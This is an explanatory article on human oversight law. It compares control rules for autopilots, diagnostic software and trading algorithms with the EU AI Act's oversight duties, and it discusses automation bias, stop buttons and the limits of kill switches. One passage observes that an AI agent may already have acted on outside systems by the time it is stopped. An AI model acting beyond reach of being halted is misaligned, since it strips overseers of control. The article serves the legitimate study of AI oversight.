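# Human control requirements in aviation, medicine and algorithmic trading as precedents for AI oversight law

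## What human control requirements are and why AI law looks to older ones

A human control requirement is a legal rule that a person must be able to direct, correct or stop an automated system while it works. Regulators wrote such rules for autopilots, diagnostic software and programs that trade on exchanges before today's artificial intelligence (AI) existed, and legislators now write similar ones for AI in general. The rules require what is commonly called human oversight, meaning that people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it.

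A legislature can easily require that a person be in control, but whether that person has any actual control depends on details the law may leave open, such as how much time the person has, what the screen shows, and what happens to an employee who disagrees with the machine. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers could formally change the result. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes advisers with too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

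The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective control from work by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers had a means of intervening but little of the other three. Aviation, medicine and trading are of interest because people in those fields have long worked under control rules and have had accidents under them.

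### Three fields with older rules

An airliner's autopilot can hold a heading, altitude and speed, and follow a programmed route for most of a flight. The pilots choose its settings, watch the instruments, and fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects or does something they did not intend. A hand-over is the moment when an automated system returns control to a person, and in the air it can come with little warning. Aviation law gives the captain final authority, meaning the legal power of one named person to decide, whatever the machine or other people advise. This rule has always applied alongside others that require the captain to hold a licence and train regularly in simulators, and a regulator to certify the aircraft.

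In medicine, software is mostly used to advise clinicians. Programs analyze scans, flag possible disease or estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Some are classed as software as a medical device, meaning software that serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, without being part of a hardware device. Manufacturers must satisfy medical device law before selling such software. Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient, and regulators treat only some of it as a device. Either way, a licensed clinician decides on the treatment and may have to answer for the decision before a court or a professional body. Clinicians often have more time than pilots, and can order another test when they doubt the software.

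In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or size. A program can send and cancel many orders before a person has read one, so nobody could approve each order by hand. European law therefore puts much of the control before and around the trading. Firms must test their algorithms, set limits in advance, monitor what the algorithms do, and keep a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

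### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when they approve each action a system takes, and on the loop when they watch the system and step in when needed. A radiologist who signs every report is in the loop. An employee who monitors a trading algorithm is on the loop, and so is a pilot during most of a flight on autopilot.

Definitions of "human in the loop" vary. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the term for any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, but they add that this common definition is misleading because people affect algorithmic systems in many other ways. They report that more than forty government policies in the United States call for human oversight or involvement. They object that legislators add a person because people do some things better than algorithms, without asking how the two will work together. They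 call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They look for better models in the regulation of railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which is one reason debates on AI law refer to older fields.

Both arrangements are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, over other evidence. A doctor shows this bias by signing a wrong computer diagnosis or by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing. The bias is much older than current AI and has long been documented in aviation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as hard to combat because its causes are a mixture of technical, psychological, social and normative factors. People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.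 Automation bias matters for the law because it can turn an approval step into a formality. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. A later section covers experiments on how often people do this.

### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than misplaced trust. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge began from the premise that designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

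Taking over a process requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also demands more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge of how the process behaves decays too, since people best recall what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of it, but an operator who must respond to an alarm immediately does not have that time.

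Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge also described it as "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that a firm installed because it decides faster and on more information than the operator. Even an attentive operator cannot check such a computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

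She suggested that operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. She also thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

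Bainbridge based this argument on other researchers' experiments and on experience in plants, and she did not measure how much skill operators lose. Her argument also fits some jobs better than others. The half-hour limit applies rather well to a quiet cockpit at cruising altitude, but less well to radiologists, who have a steady supply of scans to look at and for whom losing skill is probably the larger worry. Still, any law that leaves emergencies to a person who does not otherwise do the work has to address her argument.

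### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains the most explicit attempt so far to write human oversight into general AI law. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, did not find the term "human oversight" in the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy. In 2020, a Commission White Paper listed several forms of it: a person reviews an output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the system and can intervene or switch it off, or the designers build in limits at which the system passes the decision to a person.

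The Act itself leaves the choice among such forms largely open. Its oversight duties concern high-risk AI systems, the category that must meet the Act's strictest duties, and they fall on two parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it. The deployer uses it in its work. Under Article 14 the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, lists in paragraph 4 what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

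- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm.

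The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but it is much harder to establish whether the person beside it understands the system or would dare to press the button. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the Act demands a capability, while a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a record that somebody received training. The item on automation bias is weaker still, because it concerns only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that Article 14 places the duty on the provider,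 although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, under the deployer's workload and management.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

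The Act does not specify what "authority" and "support" mean in daily work. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a non-binding self-assessment aid for EU institutions, is more concrete. It recommends that operators be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal and have a maximum workload per shift. Managers should also periodically test how operators decide without the system, and plant simulated anomalies to keep them alert. Both measures address the problems Bainbridge raised. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into service until its designers have fixed it.

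### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The main start date for high-risk systems was originally 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date without changing the wording of either article. The legislators' reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

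Systems already on the market are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private clinic could keep using an unchanged diagnostic program from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying, though medical device law still would.

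The Act also defers to older law in each of the three fields. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's certification and enforcement. For medical devices and some other products, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules of financial services law. This helps banks that score borrowers, but trading algorithms are not on the Annex III list.

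### When a precedent transfers

Calling a human control rule from aviation, medicine or trading a precedent for AI law implies that the rule would also work for AI. This means that legislators can write the same duty for AI and firms can carry it out, that the conditions under which the rule worked also exist for AI, and that the rule would have the same effect.

A rule requiring kill functionality is simple enough to copy, and the "stop" button in Article 14 already resembles it, but the conditions that make it work in trading may be missing for AI. In trading, the firm and the exchange have records of every open order, and a cancelled order has no further effect. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with tools, may already have sent messages or changed files on other people's computers when somebody stops it, and there may be no complete list of what it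 started. Even with such a list, the rule reduces harm only if people stop the agent in time.

The same effect is the hardest part to establish, because it requires knowing what the rule achieved in its original field. Flying is very safe, but training, certification and accident investigation all contributed to that, so nobody can simply credit the captain's final authority. There can be no evidence from operation under the AI Act's binding duties before December 2027. Until then, the evidence has to come from the older fields and from experiments, and the following sections use both to test all three parts.

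## What aviation law requires of pilots and autopilots

Aviation law makes one person on every flight responsible for the aircraft and gives that person final authority over its operation. In the United States, under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general operating rules as far as necessary to meet the emergency, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report on the deviation if the agency requests one.

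The pilot can therefore act first and explain afterwards. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, points out that US regulations give this power to the pilot in command alone, not to the airline.

The international counterpart is Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Its current edition, *Rules of the Air* (2024) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. It also makes this pilot responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains responsible while the autopilot or the other pilot flies. The captain may depart from the rules only where safety makes it absolutely necessary. Before the flight, the captain must study the available information,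 which for longer or instrument flights includes the weather, the fuel needed and an alternative plan. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) adopted the sentence on final authority word for word into EU law.

*The Pilot in Command and the FARs* (Speciale and Venhuizen, 2007) explains that under the US definition, the pilot in command must have final authority and responsibility for the flight, be designated as pilot in command, and hold the ratings that the aircraft requires. Airlines must designate one of at least two pilots to be in command. In small private aircraft it can be less clear who is in command, and other people on board remain responsible for their own conduct even though one person has final authority. In one case, an employer handled the radio and read checklists while his employee flew, and the aircraft nearly landed with its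 wheels up. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) upheld a fifteen-day suspension of the employer's licence for his own conduct, without deciding that he had been in command.

Speciale and Venhuizen describe three recognised exceptions to the pilot in command's liability under section 91.3, one of them for reasonable reliance, although the section's wording seems to make the pilot liable for everything that goes wrong. The NTSB has also refused to hold flight instructors strictly liable. It cleared an instructor whose experienced student suddenly cut the power and braked with 300 feet of runway left.

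### Taking control back from the autopilot

A pilot's final authority depends on being able to take control back from the autopilot, so the design rules for large aircraft specify in some detail how this must work. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* covers the autopilot and the autothrust, which controls engine power.

Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage both the autopilot and the autothrust. The autopilot's disengagement controls must be on both control wheels, or their equivalent, and the autothrust's must be on the thrust levers, so that a pilot can take over without letting go of the controls or searching a panel for a switch. The manufacturer must also assess, as a hazard in its own right, what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command.

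A startled pilot may pull on the controls without pressing the button that disconnects the autopilot. The autopilot therefore must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it, and the crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. Without such a requirement, a pilot could have to strain against the autopilot, or could overpower it and find the aircraft in a dangerous condition.

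Other requirements limit how much the aircraft's flight path may be disturbed when the autopilot disengages and the pilot takes over. The regulation calls a disturbance a "transient" if neither the crew's inputs nor outside conditions explain it. Under normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor transient, which might slightly increase the crew's workload and cause passengers some discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, a significant transient is acceptable. It may considerably reduce safety margins and even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

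The crew must also know that they have control. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must promptly receive a visual and an audible warning, distinct from all other cockpit warnings. A less urgent caution is enough when the autothrust disengages. These alerts prevent both pilots from believing that the autopilot is still flying when it is not. They do not explain why it disengaged, and the lack of an explanation mattered in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

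Pilots can also misunderstand an autopilot that is working normally. An autopilot has several modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and it can switch between them automatically. The cockpit must display the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and changes between modes. The position of the selector switch does not count as a display, presumably because it shows what the pilot chose rather than what the system is doing.

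Under the regulation, an autopilot may not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or steer it into a hazardous deviation, even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The autopilot's safety case therefore depends partly on the pilot, and a manufacturer who overestimates how quickly pilots react may certify an unsafe design. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 called such assumptions into question.

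### The cockpit as a whole

A cockpit can contain many systems that each work well and still confuse the people who use them together. Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, covers the equipment individually and in combination. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the manufacturer must show that qualified pilots with training on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks that go with it. The requirements address several ways in which a design can defeat a competent crew:

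- Information must be clear and precise enough for the task, so that pilots do not misread it.
- Pilots must be able to reach and use the controls in a way that fits the urgency of the task.
- Where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to see what effect their actions have had.
- Equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the crew must have the means to manage the errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

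The US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* gives the purpose as reducing crew errors caused by design and helping crews detect and manage the errors they still make.

The duty to help crews manage errors does not cover malicious or reckless acts, violence, or errors of skill in flying by hand. The last exception is reasonable in a design rule, since a display cannot teach someone to fly. But it makes training solely responsible for maintaining manual skill, which Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

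Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains many of the same ideas, but the aviation rules are much more specific about the moment when a pilot takes over from the autopilot. They cover where the control must be, what the warning must be like, and how difficult the recovery may be. Regulators can be this specific because they know who will sit in the cockpit and roughly what an aircraft does when the autopilot disengages. Article 14 covers everything from recruitment software to border control, so equivalent rules for AI would probably have to come from technical standards for particular uses.

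### Licences, crews and investigations

Pilots need a licence to fly, and for airliners they also need a type rating, a qualification for that particular model. Airline pilots regularly return to the simulator for training and checks, where they practise handling failures they may never meet in service. Even so, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to keep the skills they need without it. The agency has encouraged pilots to keep up their manual flying.

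Airlines in the United States must use at least two pilots. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the EU requires two pilots for commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Some turboprops may fly with one pilot. The second pilot shares the work and takes over if the first falls ill. Only one has final authority, but both watch the automation and each other.

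The regulator has to certify an aircraft before it enters service. Under the FAA's division of responsibility, the manufacturer designs and builds systems that perform their intended function, and must design them for the performance and behaviour that can be expected of real pilots. The pilot uses those systems to conduct the flight safely in the conditions that arise, and the airline supports the pilot before and during the flight. But when a flight meets conditions that nobody foresaw, the pilot has to manage with whatever the aircraft offers.

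Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens must start an investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Most failures of control end without an accident, so aviation also depends on people reporting them. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain occurrences, and bars employers from punishing them for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Serbia's Civil Aviation Directorate applies the same regulation, although Serbia is outside the EU. In the United States, NASA collects voluntary reports, and 14 CFR 91.25 bars the FAA from using them to penalise pilots unless they concern an accident or a crime.

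This protection matters especially for a rule on human control, because a pilot who noticed a wrong autopilot mode thirty seconds late and corrected it has good reason not to report it. Without such reports, regulators would learn about confusing displays mainly from crashes.

### Automating tasks rather than aircraft

The FAA's framework, which the agency offers as an initial step and not as binding law, starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks, not the whole aircraft. The agency considers the term "autonomous aircraft" too broad to derive requirements from. For example, an aircraft may hold its altitude automatically while the pilot talks to air traffic control and decides where to land. A regulator therefore has to ask how much of each task the machine can perform and how much is left to the pilot. The framework sorts the answers into four categories.

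| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Aircraft automation has to be more reliable when the pilot is less able to intervene. An ordinary airliner autopilot is supervised automation. The pilot monitors it and must be able to recognise when it goes wrong and take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, but the pilot performs the task in any conditions where it doesn't work. Autonomous automation has to identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible condition, because nobody can step in.

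The categories also affect what pilots must learn, although the FAA admits that it has no method for determining which knowledge and skills they no longer need. A regulator cannot assess risk simply by adding up the automated tasks, because their combined complexity can become a significant risk of its own. The pilot must predict their combined effect early enough to intervene.

The task-based approach would also be useful in general AI law. A single recruitment system might find applicants' addresses, rank the applicants, and send rejections. A person might supervise the ranking closely while nobody looks at the rejections, and calling the whole system "human-supervised" would hide that difference.

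### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, in which one of two pilots may sleep while the other controls the aircraft alone. Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA about flying with fewer pilots. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot of a long-haul flight would leave the cockpit to rest during cruise, and the other would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes. Under "single-pilot operations", a possible later step, one pilot would fly from departure to arrival.

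In an EU-funded study for EASA, Rutten and colleagues examined whether the first concept could be as safe as today's flights with two pilots in the cockpit. They used earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the experimental procedure, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes. This included a 15-minute recovery period after waking, during which the pilot could neither act nor take part in decisions.

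Most participants in the experiments on system failures had difficulty keeping to this recovery period. Several called a fixed time artificial, and found it especially unrealistic when the resting pilot was the pilot in command, who would have to stay out of decisions over which the law gives them final authority. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep (sleep inertia) can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment on sleep found no effect on how crews performed, but it had few participants. Crews also reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

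The absence of cross-checking was a larger problem. In one scenario, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural replacement for a second pilot's judgement.

A colleague is also good at noticing that a pilot has fallen ill. One simulation study suggested that this takes 90 seconds on average. A co-pilot can see sweating, closing eyes or illogical inputs, and can ask the pilot questions. The available sensors are less accurate, especially when the illness is partial or subtle, and software that monitors for strange inputs may detect nothing during a long cruise in which the pilot makes no inputs. A sudden loss of cabin pressure is a harder problem, because at 35,000 feet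 people typically remain capable of useful action for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety cannot currently be demonstrated, which is weaker than finding that the concept is unsafe. They could not estimate how well some of the planned systems would support the crew, because manufacturers had not supplied the details. Still, it was up to those who wanted to remove a person to prove that this would be as safe. A regulator can insist on such proof when there is a safe existing practice to compare with. The incentive to remove a person also seems modest, since the researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the limits on pilots' duty time, and they found no sign that regulators would.

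EASA accepted the conclusion and turned its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. In the longer term, a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload might support new concepts, but only after proving beneficial on normal two-pilot flights. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

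### EASA's levels for AI

EASA is preparing separate rules for AI. In a paper for ICAO, it distinguishes four levels according to the relationship between the system and its user, and states that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough. Level 0 systems provide information without making decisions, and Level 1 systems assist people. At Level 2, "human-AI teaming", a system can take decisions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the user may be remote or not present at all. EASA (2026) first explores Level 3 in a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, on which it invited comments until 12 August 2026.

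EASA's first regulatory proposal for AI covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (November 2025). EASA presents this proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so the Act's oversight requirement would enter aviation law through it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular aviation domains.

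The FAA advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because "automation is a tool, not a person", and such terms can mislead people about what a system can do. EASA, however, uses "teaming" as the name of a level. The FAA's advice seems sound because people readily over-trust automation, although neither document includes a test of whether the word makes a difference.

The role of the pilot in command is harder to define when a machine does most of the flying. Blanks and colleagues, who include employees of the drone company Wing and the air-taxi developer Wisk, distinguish control from command. In their view, automation could take over all the duties of the pilot who handles the controls without acquiring the authority to break a rule in an emergency. They leave open whether a person could exercise that authority in advance, by configuring how the aircraft will respond, and whether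 one person could hold it for several flights at once. Deciding in advance would be a different kind of authority, because section 91.3 relies on a pilot who can see the emergency.

### When no pilot can fly

Emergency autoland already flies aircraft without a pilot's help. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in May 2020, selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded real activation.

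That activation happened in Colorado on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. Both pilots were fit to fly, but they left the system on. Their company gave as its reasons icing, mountains, cloud, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the all-or-nothing design of the emergency system. It said the pilots had acted under their emergency authority in section 91.3, monitored the system, and been ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

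On this account, the pilots retained final authority and used it to let the system fly the plane. But the system kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" by radio, and the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The company later denied that anybody had been incapacitated. Although the law was clear about who was in command, the controller had no reliable way to find out whether that person was able to act.

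One successful landing is also weak evidence of the system's reliability, particularly as two capable pilots were watching it. Regulators have continued to approve the system on the basis of certification. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reported that both agencies had accepted emergency autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) noted that passengers in the Epic can start the system from several places in the cabin.

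A passenger who activates Autoland has no pilot's licence, no type rating and no final authority over the flight. In the FAA's terms, Autoland appears to be alternative automation while a capable pilot is on board, and autonomous automation when the only people left are passengers who cannot fly. Regulators accept this in small aircraft, but EASA has not agreed to let one of two airline pilots leave the cockpit to rest for two hours or more. These positions are consistent because Autoland replaces a pilot who can no longer fly, so even an imperfect system is likely to save lives. The longer rest would instead remove a second pilot who could be checking the first.

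## What medical law requires of clinicians and diagnostic software

The FAA certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, so it can match its requirements for the aircraft to what it expects of the pilot. Medical law separates these tasks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the device law that governs software, while professional law governs clinicians, mainly through state medical boards that grant and withdraw licences. The FDA may not interfere with how a doctor uses a lawfully marketed device on a patient, and the boards do not test software. Europe has a similar division, in which the EU sets device rules and member states control medical licences.

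The laws governing diagnostic software and those governing clinicians depend on each other. Device regulators demand less of some software because they expect a clinician to check its advice, while medical boards hold clinicians responsible for using software that most of them cannot test. Employers mostly determine whether clinicians have enough time to check the advice, and neither set of laws regulates employers closely on this point.

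### How the EU classifies medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from the lowest risk to the highest. Its Rule 11 classifies software, including software that is itself a medical device, mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
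| The same, where a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Any other medical purpose | I |

Manufacturers of class I software can generally declare for themselves that it complies with the law. For class IIa and above, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated.

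Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision would do, regardless of whether the program explains its advice well enough for a clinician to check it. EU law also defines medical software broadly. In 2017 the Court of Justice, in a case brought by the French industry association Snitem, held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. US law can leave the same kind of program unregulated if the clinician can review the advice.

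### "Competent human intervention"

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) traces the American approach to the "Draft Software Policy", a general policy statement on computer products that the agency prepared in 1989. An earlier draft dated from 1987. The FDA proposed not to actively regulate programs that advise clinicians if there was "competent human intervention" before any effect on a patient's health. The clinician had to be able to use judgement and experience to check and interpret the output.

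This wording relies mostly on the clinician's competence. But even an excellent doctor cannot check a program's advice without any information about how it was reached, and may not have time to check it when that information is available. Medical software multiplied and grew more complex after 1989, and the FDA withdrew the draft policy in 2005 without ever finalizing it.

### The four criteria of the Cures Act

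Congress took up the idea again in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and this time specified what the software must offer the clinician. Under the Act, clinical decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body.
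2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion keeps most diagnostic AI inside device law. Software that marks a suspicious nodule on a scan or detects an irregular heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG) is a device, however well its output is explained. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings count as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. The criterion is a poor guide to what a clinician can check, since a cardiologist can read an ECG. It mostly preserves the status of products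 that the FDA had already regulated for years.

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that gives a professional a list of options, even a ranked one, but not software that directs the professional's judgement. "Professional" includes nurses, pharmacists and others with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their families always fails this criterion, because the exemption depends on having a trained person as an intermediary between the program and the patient.

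The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of a meaningful check. The FDA recommends that the developer state who should use the software and on which patients, and identify the input data. The developer should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data. Too much information can make the check harder, so the agency wants the most relevant facts shown first and the rest available on request.

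One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. The FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which items from the record it used, which variables influenced the result, or whether the training cases resemble the patient. A large training set and a good average result are not enough to exempt it, because the doctor has to judge whether the advice fits the patient.

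The agency points out that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion.

The US health secretary can bring a program back under device law even if it meets all four criteria. The secretary must first find that the program would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and must give notice and a period for comment.

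### The 2026 revision

The FDA has changed its reading of the criteria more than once, although the statute has stayed the same. Its final guidance, issued in September 2022, significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft and excluded software for time-critical decisions, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 guidance held back innovation and imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

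The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) considers them more than minor and finds it unusual that the agency made them without asking for public comment.

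The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the third criterion because it doesn't offer options, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device law against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency will still actively regulate it as a device.

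This leniency makes the clinician's check less reliable, because a doctor who receives one option only has to agree to it instead of comparing several. The developer will also usually be the first to judge whether just one option is appropriate. However, the policy is easier to reverse than a statutory exemption because the guidance is not binding and the software is still legally a device.

The revision also removed time pressure from the third criterion, so it now counts only under the fourth. At a public briefing recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that a program predicting a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event can benefit from the new leniency, but not one predicting that risk for the next 24 hours, because the clinician would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction. They added that not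 every warning of harm within 24 hours fails for this reason.

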